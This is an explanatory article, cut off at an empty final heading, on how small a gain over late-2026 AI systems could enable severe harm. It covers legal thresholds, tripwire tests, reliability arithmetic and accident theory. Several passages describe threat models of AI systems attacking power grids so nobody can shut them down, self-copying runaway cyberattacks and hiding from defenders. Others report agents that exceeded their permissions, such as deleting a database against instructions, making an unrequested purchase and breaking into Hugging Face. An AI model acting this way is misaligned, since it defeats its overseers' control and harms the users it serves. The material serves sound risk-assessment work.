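# Low-capability AI catastrophes: how small an advance over present systems could cause severe harm

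## What does the question ask?

A low-capability AI catastrophe is a large disaster that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes, or helps people cause, with abilities only slightly beyond those of systems already in use. The subject belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it. Much of that field's writing on catastrophe is about superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system could presumably get around almost any defence, so writers who assume one seldom need to ask which of its abilities would do the damage. That question matters much more for less capable systems.

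The question is mostly about large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce text and computer code. Developers increasingly run them as agents, which use tools to take many steps towards a goal with little human help. The baseline for "a little beyond" is the best of these systems in use in late 2026, and a capability increase is any gain over that baseline.

The question has two forms. The first asks for the smallest capability increase that would allow a given harm, such as several thousand deaths. The second asks for the largest harm that a given modest increase, such as the step from one model to its successor, would allow. The worst possible harm probably rises in jumps as capability increases, because a pathway, meaning a chain of steps that leads from an AI system to the harm, can be impossible to complete until the system manages the hardest step.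 Answering one form therefore may not answer the other, as it would if harm rose smoothly, so the choice between them depends on the decision at hand. The first is more useful to a government that plans years ahead, and the second to a company about to release a slightly better model.

In both forms of the question, "small" is hard to define because capability has no single scale. Nobody can say whether a large gain in biology alone is a smaller increase than a slight gain in every area. Both forms are also about what could happen rather than what is likely to happen.

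### Capability, access and exposure

Suppose an office manager asks a language model, through a chat window, how to merge two customer databases. She reads the answer and does the work herself, so she may notice if the answer is wrong. A month later, her company connects the same model to its servers as an agent and gives it the administrator's passwords. Nobody has retrained the model, and it would score the same on any test, but it can now merge or erase both databases before she has read any of its output.

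The system's capability, meaning what it can do when it has the tools and access a task needs, has stayed the same. Its access, meaning the tools, permissions, money and connections that people give it, has grown. Exposure is how much of the world depends on the system or lies within its reach. One company's databases are a small exposure. If ten thousand companies, including hospitals, give the same model their passwords, a mistake it makes under a condition they share can harm all of them on the same day.

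The distinction affects how to read developers' claims. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction, if it has "the right tools and access". That claim describes the model's capability, not what any one customer's copy can reach. Test results also tend to understate capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test as a lower bound, because better software around a model can later draw more out of it. Some apparent capability increases in 2027 may therefore come from abilities that 2026 models already have.

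Those models are strong but uneven. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as OpenAI's frontier model for the hardest projects, and both new models carry a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity and a "High" one for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to press accounts of tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). They do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). By OpenAI's own figures, its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a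 person two to four hours, double the share in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes from company data of this kind that benchmarks badly overstate what the models can do in practice, and he expects the gap to matter for forecasts too.

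### How much harm counts

There is no agreed threshold at which a serious accident becomes a catastrophe, but two American states have set one in law. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same definition. The number 50 is a political choice, and it was 100 in an earlier version of California's bill, which the Assembly also analysed.

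Size is only part of the legal test. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct, which the New York State Legislature lists in the amending bill:

- expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
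- evasion of its developer's or user's control.

Both states exclude lawful activity of the federal government, information that is publicly accessible anyway, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute (for California, see Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's act adds that a fall in share prices is not property damage. On a plain reading, the laws leave out several candidates for a low-capability catastrophe. An agent that blacks out a region by mistake while following its instructions would not qualify, because it has committed no crime and evaded nobody. A war that grows out of the American government's lawful use of a model would not qualify either. New York's act also leaves out harm from any model whose training took less than 10^26 computing operations.

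OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a far higher threshold. The April 2025 version defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Economic damage is broader than property damage, so a long outage that wrecks no equipment could qualify. OpenAI also uses the lower threshold for legal purposes. Its governance framework of May 2026 gives the figures as 50 deaths and $1 billion, whereas the state laws also count serious injuries. The higher threshold may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*, a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

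From here on, a severe outcome means thousands of deaths or about $100 billion of damage. This is close to OpenAI's threshold and a hundred times the states' threshold for financial damage. The legal threshold would make the question too easy, since a single airliner crash exceeds it and an AI system could contribute to such a crash today. A threshold of many millions of deaths would shift attention back to the very powerful systems that the question is meant to leave out. Two higher levels still matter: a global catastrophe, which seriously damages human well-being across the world and kills at least ten million people, and human extinction. A pathway to the first level need not lead to the others. A pandemic can keep spreading after it has killed a few thousand people, but engineers eventually restore a failed network.

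### Where the question comes from

Kaj Sotala, a researcher who worked with the Foundational Research Institute, posed an early version of the question in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). The standard story at the time was roughly that a research group would build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle the whole range of human intellectual work, and that the AGI would make itself superintelligent, escape and take over the world. Critics replied that so specific a chain of events was improbable. Sotala answered that any one of several routes could lead to catastrophe. For illustration, if five independent routes each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Real routes are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure would differ, but several routes would still make catastrophe more likely than one would.

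Sotala's central idea is that an AI needs only certain "crucial capabilities" to be dangerous. People fear superintelligence because they assume it would have every ability needed to take over the world. A system with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it failed at much that an ordinary person finds easy. Sotala focused on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, but allowed that there were probably others. A machine would need to be superior only in the dimensions of intelligence that let it do damage, so the common objection that no machine will be superior in all of them fails.

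How much of a crucial capability an AI needs to cause severe harm depends on the defences against it. Sotala pointed out, for example, that the skill in biological attack needed to threaten the world depends on how good the world's biological defences are. Access can also substitute for skill. A person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear arsenal. Sotala therefore described ways an AI might gain power without escaping. A company might put it in charge for profit, or because competitors had done so. Or it might remain an adviser in name, while people followed its advice because it had never been wrong and they feared losing their jobs if they ignored it.

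Sotala also lowered the level of harm that such an AI would have to reach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". Sotala added the term *major strategic advantage* for a lead large enough "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where catastrophic means ten million deaths or more. An AI with aims of its own might act before it had the larger advantage, even with poor odds, if rival systems were also gaining strength and it could lose whatever chance it had by waiting. It could kill enormous numbers of people even if it failed to take over anything. The turmoil afterwards could weaken the institutions that would have to contain the next such system.

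By the standard of a search that starts from the systems of late 2026, this threshold is still high. Ten million deaths is more than a thousand times several thousand, and most of Sotala's scenarios feature an AGI that turns against its makers. The futurist David Wood tried to manage with fewer assumptions. Sceptics, as Wood (2023), in *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?*, complained, often attack a premise that the worry does not need, for instance that computer chips will keep improving at their old rate or that language models truly understand what they write. He therefore listed the conditions that he thought a catastrophe did need. There must be a software system that

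1. can influence what happens in the real world, directly or through people;
2. has access, directly or indirectly, to physical mechanisms that can seriously harm humans;
3. operates in ways that people might fail to understand or anticipate;
4. can anticipate what people might do and carry out countermeasures;
5. can act quickly or stealthily enough that nobody switches it off before the damage is done.

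Wood deliberately wrote "software" rather than "AI" because people can argue endlessly about whether a machine is intelligent, but no one denies that software exists and does harm when it has bugs or someone hacks it. His examples were Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, and WannaCry, malicious software that disabled hospital equipment in 2017.

The list is shorter than most, though it could probably be shorter still. One reader, Nikos Helios, objected that the fourth condition might be unnecessary. A system could launch fifty plans at once, and if people failed to stop even one or two in time, it would not matter that the system had foreseen nothing. Wood's own examples support the objection, since WannaCry spread through hospitals without being able to predict what their staff would do. The fourth condition applies to a catastrophe that resembles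 a war, in which an opponent adapts, but not to one that resembles a reactor meltdown, in which an accident escalates on its own. The third condition is also unnecessary if a human attacker understands the software and directs it. That leaves reach into the world, a route to physical harm, and speed. The first two depend largely on access and exposure, and even speed is relative, because it depends on how long people take to find a way to shut the system off.

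### Why the answer matters

The smaller the increase in capability needed to cause severe harm, the earlier precautions have to be ready. If some pathway needs no increase, the precautions against it are already late. The time available also depends on how fast systems are improving. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the pace, an increase that planners expected in two years would arrive in one. The estimate deserves some caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

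The right precautions also depend on the answer. If an AI lacks an ability it would need to cause a catastrophe, developers can test for that ability before each release and agree in advance what they will do when it appears. The AI strategist Holden Karnofsky has proposed "tripwire" capabilities for this purpose. If the AI lacks the necessary access, its operators can withhold the passwords. If the problem is society's exposure to such disasters, spare systems and better public health defences help, whether or not an AI sets off the disaster. Offline backups, or requiring a second person to approve an order, can also work against a system of modest ability, though a superintelligence might defeat them.

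In an essay of November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The company named perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the most promising basis for those thresholds, alongside other evaluations. Sotala's argument gives a reason not to rely on perplexity alone, because if severe harm depends on a few abilities, a model could gain the last of them while its perplexity barely changed.

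## How can one search for the smallest sufficient increase?

No established method exists for finding the smallest capability increase that could lead to a severe outcome. But researchers have written scenarios, designed tests for dangerous abilities and asked experts for probabilities, and this work, though done for other purposes, provides most of what such a method would need. Anyone combining it must first define the quantity they are looking for.

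### The target

Let c₀ be the capability of the late-2026 baseline, d a capability increase, A a system's access and E the world's exposure to it. Let H be the harm that a pathway causes within a chosen period, such as five years. The target, in notation that is not standard in the field, is

d* = the smallest d such that, for at least one pathway, P(H ≥ S | c₀ + d, A, E) ≥ p

d* is the smallest increase that gives some pathway a probability of at least p of causing harm of at least S. S is the threshold for a severe outcome, and p is a choice about how much risk to tolerate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls for models that would estimate the probability that a given system exceeds a harm threshold within a set period. With such a model, one could find d* by raising the modeled capability until the probability reached p.

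Strictly, c₀ and d are lists of abilities, so comparing two increases requires a common unit, and time is a practical one. If developers would probably need four months to achieve one increase and two years to achieve another, the four-month increase is smaller for planning purposes, whichever abilities it involves. However, an answer in months goes out of date when the pace of progress changes.

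A change in access or exposure can matter as much as a change in d. Suppose a mistake by an agent costs each company that uses it $10 million. The total is $10 billion if the mistake affects 1,000 companies, but it reaches $100 billion, a severe outcome, if the same model makes the mistake at 10,000. Greater access usually makes a pathway more likely to succeed, and greater exposure increases the harm. Either can lower d*, and if they grow far enough, d* reaches zero. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call a similar condition a "state of vulnerability". In that state, an AI system has or could obtain everything it would need to cause a disaster except a trigger, such as a malfunction or a goal that its makers did not intend. Wider use of AI can also raise d*, for instance if hospitals use it to detect attacks, so the direction of the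 effect has to be checked in each case.

### Starting from past disasters

With the target defined, the search can go through five steps:

1. Collect disasters that a few people, unskilled people or a software fault have already caused.
2. For each one, list what an AI system would lack if it were to repeat or enlarge the disaster.
3. Ask whether access could replace any of the missing abilities.
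4. Test present systems for the abilities that remain.
5. Combine the pathways into one estimate.

The search can begin with past disasters, which show that a pathway can work without a superintelligence. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, pairs six kinds of AI risk with historical events. In 2001, someone with advanced laboratory equipment and the skill to use it sent anthrax spores through the American post, killing five people and infecting 17. In May 2010, one large sell order and the reactions of automated trading programs wiped almost $1 trillion off American share values, which rebounded within half an hour. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, adds NotPetya, malicious software that spread in 2017 largely through two hacking tools and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

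None of these events was severe, so one has to ask what would make them worse. Another market crash would require no new ability, since fairly simple programs caused the original, but the losses would have to last. Another NotPetya would have to do ten times the damage. To repeat the anthrax attack, an AI system would need a laboratory and someone to work in it, and even an exact repeat would fall far short of thousands of deaths.

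Chin breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence, such as a model that can hack, an attack, and the loss of critical infrastructure. Chin also sorts the risks along seven dimensions, one of which separates harm that an AI causes by succeeding from harm that it causes by failing. A searcher should look for different things in each case, because a missing ability protects people from an attack but may be the cause of an accident. A more capable system may make fewer mistakes, but its accidents could still be more dangerous because people give a better system more access and check its work less.

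Published scenarios can add to the historical list, but few are detailed enough to use. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, but only 12 described the result concretely enough to estimate its cost. The estimates ran from $30 billion to about $550 trillion. The researchers sorted the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun). A *deviation* is easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they took from an American government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. *Bounded loss of control* does great damage that people can eventually contain. *Strict loss of control* is permanent, as human extinction would be. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four were strict.

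A low-capability catastrophe would most likely be bounded. Measuring severity and persistence separately should help find one, since a system may need little ability to start a severe failure and much more to keep it going while people try to stop it. But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both measures, so their chart cannot show a disaster that is severe but brief.

### Missing abilities and access

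One way to list the abilities a disaster requires is to write it out as a story. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt wrote four such stories about GPT2030++, an imagined successor to GPT-4. GPT2030++ programs, hacks and persuades at a superhuman level, thinks five times as fast as a person, copies itself and plans about as well as a human.

In one story, a user leaves the system collecting facts about physics for weeks. The system begins to break into other computers for more processing power, then attacks power grids and communications so that nobody can shut it down. In another, companies compete by making their AI managers ever more ruthless, until one manager fills the world's homes with cheap robots that carry a hidden weapon. In the story Steinhardt calls "Hacking Gone Awry", a government launches a cyberattack with an AI that makes smaller copies of itself. Some copies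 lose the instruction to stay on target and spread to a large share of the world's computers and phones. In the last story, terrorists steal a protein-design model and spend two years making a deadly virus.

Steinhardt put the chance that something like each story is possible at between 3% and 20%, assuming that a system at least as capable as GPT2030++ exists. The chance that each disaster happens is lower, because a system would still have to attempt it and succeed. He found the stories about competition and the runaway cyberattack the most plausible, and the one about the virus the least.

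Steinhardt's stories involve too much ability and too much harm for a search that starts from late 2026, because he was looking for extinction or something comparably permanent. They are more useful if one removes abilities one at a time and checks whether a smaller disaster still follows. The runaway cyberattack requires hacking and self-copying but hardly any persuasion, and it would be a severe outcome long before it disabled most of the world's computers. The virus story requires neither self-copying nor persuasion, because people do the planning and the laboratory work. The abilities whose removal would prevent even the smaller disaster are the crucial capabilities, in Sotala's sense.

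Working through the details can also reveal obstacles. Systems engineers told Steinhardt that a large AI would run about a thousand times less efficiently on hijacked home computers than on specialised chips. Two biologists thought that his exact virus plot was probably infeasible, but that other routes to a very deadly virus were more feasible. He found hacking and biological weapons harder than he had expected, and moderately lowered his overall probability of catastrophe.

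Access may also make up for an ability on the list that a system lacks. An agent that cannot break into a server can still get in if someone gives it the password, and an agent without hands can pay a contractor if it has a bank account. Stix and colleagues divide an AI system's circumstances into its deployment context (what people use it for, and where), its affordances (the tools and resources it can reach) and its permissions (what it may do with them). For instance, an agent might be able to reach a social media site but have permission only to read posts. They describe two minor incidents in which agents had more freedom to act than their tasks required. A coding agent deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

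Stix and colleagues focus on access because researchers disagree about which capabilities would lead to a loss of control and at what level. Companies' thresholds also tend to cover one ability at a time, although a disaster might require several together. Access is easier to inspect and restrict than capabilities are. But as they acknowledge, every restriction also makes a system less useful, so commercial and military pressure will tend to loosen the restrictions.

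### How small gains multiply

Suppose a pathway has ten steps and fails if any step fails. If an AI system completes each step with reliability r, it completes the whole pathway with probability r^10. That is 11% at 80% reliability, 35% at 90% and 60% at 95%. Raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 90% therefore more than triples the chance of completing the pathway, although a test of single steps would show only a routine improvement.

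The smallest sufficient increase also depends on the tolerated probability p. A system needs 93% reliability on each step to have a 50% chance of completing all ten, 79% to have a 10% chance, and 63% to have a 1% chance. A government that refuses to accept a 1% chance of disaster therefore has to worry about much weaker systems than one that would accept any chance below 50%.

These figures leave out two things that a real attempt would involve: a chance to try again, and opponents who might notice.

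| Reliability per step | Ten steps, no retries | One retry allowed at each step | No retries, 10% chance of discovery at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 66% | 4% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% | 21% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 35% |

A system with 80% reliability per step that can retry each failed step once succeeds at 96% of steps, so it does better than a system with 95% reliability that cannot retry. If failures do little to set back the attempt and nobody notices them, the necessary capability increase may be small or zero. The risk of discovery makes the necessary increase larger. If defenders have a 10% chance of noticing and stopping the attempt at each of ten steps, even a system that never makes a mistake succeeds only 35% of the time. To do better, it would also need to be able to hide. Retries also help only if each attempt has a fresh chance of success,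 and a model that fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge will probably fail again.

Real steps also differ in difficulty. If a system succeeds 95% of the time at each of nine steps and 5% of the time at the tenth, it completes the pathway about 3% of the time. Improving the nine easy steps to 99% leaves the total below 5%, while improving the hard step to 50% raises it to about 32%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that when one ability makes a whole pathway feasible, precautions can concentrate on that ability.

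All these calculations assume that steps succeed or fail independently and that reliability stays constant throughout the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same assumptions to show how quickly the length of a feasible task grows as per-step reliability improves. By its formula, a model has an even chance of completing about 3 steps at 80% reliability, 7 at 90%, 14 at 95% and 69 at 99%.

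Experiments suggest that real models do worse on linked problems than independent errors would predict. In *h1* (2025), a model solved 82.8% of single school mathematics problems, but only 35.1% of linked pairs and 20.1% of chains of three. If its errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5% of the pairs and 56.8% of the chains of three. The problems must have become harder for the model when they were part of a chain. Correlation between errors cannot explain the gap, because two steps that each succeed 82.8% of the time must both succeed at least 65.6% of the time, however their failures are related. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026) similarly found that agents' average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long task to 44% in the last third, and that they rarely recovered from a mistake.

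Long tasks go worse than the simple formula predicts when reliability falls along the way. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) attributes the shortfall to errors that cluster together, and calls the formula's assumption of independence "systematically wrong", but clustering alone would not make a flawless run rarer. If the average reliability is fixed, concentrating mistakes in a few bad runs leaves more runs with none.

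Multiplying the scores from short tests will probably overstate how well present systems can complete a long pathway. But a developer might close part of the gap between that estimate and actual performance without making the model much better at any single step. In *h1*, training on chains of three problems raised success on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%. A capability increase of that kind could matter a great deal but barely show in tests of separate skills.

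### Tripwires and limit evals

Nobody can fully test a pathway that ends in disaster. Karnofsky therefore proposes pairing each tripwire capability with the hardest test for it that can be run safely, and having developers delay a model if the agreed precautions are not ready.

Karnofsky sets five conditions for a good tripwire. A model with the ability must pose a plausible threat to society. Reducing that threat must be difficult, because people can simply apply an easy remedy as soon as the problem looks plausible. The possible damage must be very high, meaning a substantial chance of more than $10 billion or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. The description must be precise enough to guide a test, and the ability must be one that could appear fairly soon. On that basis Karnofsky suggests six candidates, in which an AI could:

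- guide a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- bring the weapons programme of a moderately well-funded state up to the level of a team of top experts;
- bring such a state's cyber operations up to the level of the leading intelligence services;
- greatly speed up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws;
- change far more people's minds per dollar than professional persuaders do;
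- do the work of leading AI researchers, or otherwise greatly speed up AI development.

Karnofsky calls the hardest safe tests *limit evals* (evaluations). In one, an AI would guide amateurs through a harmless laboratory task about as difficult as making a weapon, while a control group worked with only search engines and textbooks. A precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear bomb without classified information. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a disaster outside the laboratory, but testers would have no harder safe test to give it, so Karnofsky argues that developers should assume it may have the ability. Cheaper tests can give reassurance in the meantime, because a model that fails an essential part of the task would presumably fail the whole task.

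That reassurance depends on the model having to do the task in the way it was tested. A failed skill test would prove less if the model could buy help or if someone had already given it the passwords. Karnofsky's conditions also leave out some pathways that a search for the smallest increase should include, such as one that a cheap safeguard would block but that nobody has yet blocked. The levels are also rough. Karnofsky calls the whole list a sketch and says the case for very high damage is probably weaker for the two cyber tripwires than for some of the others. According to OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, the ability to find and exploit software flaws may already be part of the late-2026 baseline. Karnofsky discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through marriage to Anthropic's president.

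Companies have since become less willing to tie themselves to such thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's earlier policy linked levels of capability to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause development. The company rewrote that policy in 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argued for the change and now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake. Karnofsky himself writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the commitments never had to be ironclad to work, because a company that had published a standard would hurry to meet it to avoid embarrassment. Whichever side is right about what companies should promise, testers need to know where the dangerous abilities begin.

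### Combining the estimates

The definition of d* applies to one pathway at a time, so it can understate the overall risk. Suppose that p is 10% and that, after some small increase, three pathways each have a 4% chance of causing a severe outcome. None reaches p alone, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one severe outcome is 11.5%. That chance could range from 4%, if all three always happened together, to 12%, if no two ever did. Pathways that depend on the same missing ability are likely to become dangerous at the same time, so a planner cannot treat them as independent.

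*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* divides the estimate for each pathway into how often something triggers it, how likely it is to run to completion, and how much harm follows. The estimate needs to be a function of capability, and a study by Murray (2025), described in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), shows how to obtain part of that function. Murray showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. For each level of difficulty, the experts estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. Their estimates show how the probability rises with capability, but they cover only that step and are based on judgment rather than observed attacks.

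*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey of expert opinion, asked how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to cause different levels of harm in the five years to 2030, rather than how small an advance could cause severe harm. It consulted 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy.

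The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both fell to 12%. Environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

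These numbers are very high, and there are reasons to doubt them. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give extreme events much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They also warn against combining the 18 figures. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, which the experts did not claim. The categories overlap, so a single disaster could count under several.

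The survey does not reveal d* either. Participants said what might happen over five years, but not how much AI would have to improve for it to happen. A participant who expected rapid progress and one who thought present systems were already dangerous could have given the same answer. The survey's financial threshold matches the one for a severe outcome, but its threshold for deaths is hundreds of times higher. To estimate d* with a survey, researchers would have to ask a panel of this size Murray's kind of question about complete pathways, with access and exposure specified.

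### Where the search can go wrong

Each event added to a story can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true, yet readers often find a detailed account more believable than a bare one. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Steinhardt guarded against it by giving probabilities for "something like" each of his four stories and by saying that none was likely as written. Splitting a pathway into steps can instead make the estimate too low. An analyst who rates each of ten steps at 80% when the truth is 90% will underestimate the pathway's probability by a factor of about three. The analyst may also overlook other ways to complete a step. It is safer to also estimate the whole pathway directly and, if the two estimates disagree, to find out why.

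People searching for the smallest sufficient increase also tend to look where tests already exist. Karnofsky observes that all major efforts to set tripwires or test for dangerous abilities cover roughly the same four areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and autonomy. Chin chose three of the six risks partly because leading developers already assess them. Several lists may agree only because their writers copied one another. The Delphi survey suggests that such lists could miss excessive reliance on AI, which came 20th when specialists rated severity but eighth when all participants named their three greatest concerns. This risk depends mainly on access and exposure, so a test of a model's abilities would not detect it. A search that begins with past disasters depends less on existing tests, but it will miss a pathway with no precedent.

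Defenders adapt too. Karnofsky gives the example of an AI that is very good at fraud: after the first cases, banks would spend more on detection, partly using the same kind of AI, and might prevent most of the possible damage. An estimate that holds defences constant will exaggerate harm that builds up over many small incidents. It will be more accurate for a pathway that does all its damage in a day. Because defences change, d* can rise or fall between searches even if no new model appears.

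Finally, publishing an accurate account of the easiest route to mass harm would help anyone who wanted to take it, and Steinhardt left out the more feasible biological scenarios for that reason. Descriptions of accidents are less dangerous to publish, since the people best placed to use them are usually the operators who could prevent the accidents. For attacks, researchers can describe the general ability and the safeguards against it publicly, and share the rest only with developers and governments. Outsiders then have to trust the conclusion without checking it, as they do with METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace.

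## Would such a catastrophe be more like a meltdown or a war?

Anyone searching for the smallest sufficient increase in capability has to look for different things in an accident and in an attack. In the meltdown framing, the catastrophe is a self-reinforcing accident, and nobody aims at the final harm. In the war framing, an AI or a human actor pursues the harm against opponents who fight back. Both terms describe how the harm unfolds, whatever the setting, so a military system could cause a meltdown, and an AI could wage a war using only emails and bank transfers.

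### How a reactor accident feeds on itself

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986 began with a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down after a power cut could still run the reactor's cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The grid needed the plant's electricity that day, so its controllers delayed the test for hours, and a less prepared night shift carried it out. The accident then went through five steps:

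1. While reducing the power for the test, the operators let it fall far below the planned level. Xenon, a gas that forms in the fuel and absorbs neutrons, built up and held the reaction back.
2. To raise the power again, the operators pulled most of the control rods, which also absorb neutrons, out of the core. They had already switched off several automatic protections.
3. The test began, the pumps slowed, and more of the cooling water boiled. In this type of reactor, replacing water with steam speeds up the reaction, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons. More heat made more steam, and more steam made more heat.
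4. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the control rods back in. Their graphite tips pushed water out of the lower core and briefly sped up the reaction there.
5. Within seconds the power rose far beyond the reactor's limit, and explosions tore the core open.

The Chernobyl nuclear accident caused severe harm. About 30 people died within a few months. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, estimated that radiation could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Belarus estimated its losses over 30 years at $235 billion.

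How far such a process runs depends on k, the average number of further failures that each failure sets off. If k is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) failures in all, including the first, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 20 when k is 0.95. If k is above 1, failures multiply until something stops them or nothing is left to fail. At k = 1.1, the fiftieth round is more than 100 times the size of the first. When k is near 1, slightly faster agents or slightly closer links between them could turn a local fault into a disaster, even if each agent's abilities had hardly changed.

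### Can careful organisations prevent such accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed the best-known theory of these accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The theory depends on two properties of a system, complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, small faults combine in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one failure spreads before anyone can step in. A dam has only tight coupling, a university has only complex interactions, and a nuclear plant has both. Perrow argued that serious accidents in a system with both properties are "normal", meaning that they may be rare but no amount of care will rule them out.

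Adding safeguards helps less than one would expect, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also thought that managers of such systems face contradictory requirements. They need to let people on the spot use their own judgment because the systems are complex, but they also need central control and instant obedience because the systems are tightly coupled.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, answered by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. Their crews train constantly, duplicate critical jobs and report small errors before they grow. Authority is centralised in routine work, but in an emergency it passes to whoever understands the problem. This is a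 practical answer to Perrow's contradiction. On a carrier, a junior sailor who sees a hazard can halt flight operations.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of dangerous near misses, including some that safety measures had helped cause, and concluded that the record supported Perrow more. But none of the near misses led to an accidental nuclear war, so defenders of the Berkeley view can cite part of the record as support.

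Both theories apply to AI agents. Agents that act on one another's output have complex interactions, and the companies that use them decide how tightly to couple them. Carrier crews learn from years of experience with similar equipment, so high reliability will be hard to achieve if companies keep replacing their models. Agents may also take many actions in the time a person needs to read one alert. On the other hand, a company can rehearse a software failure thousands of times on a copy of its systems, which no reactor operator can do with a reactor.

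### Where the likeness to a reactor ends

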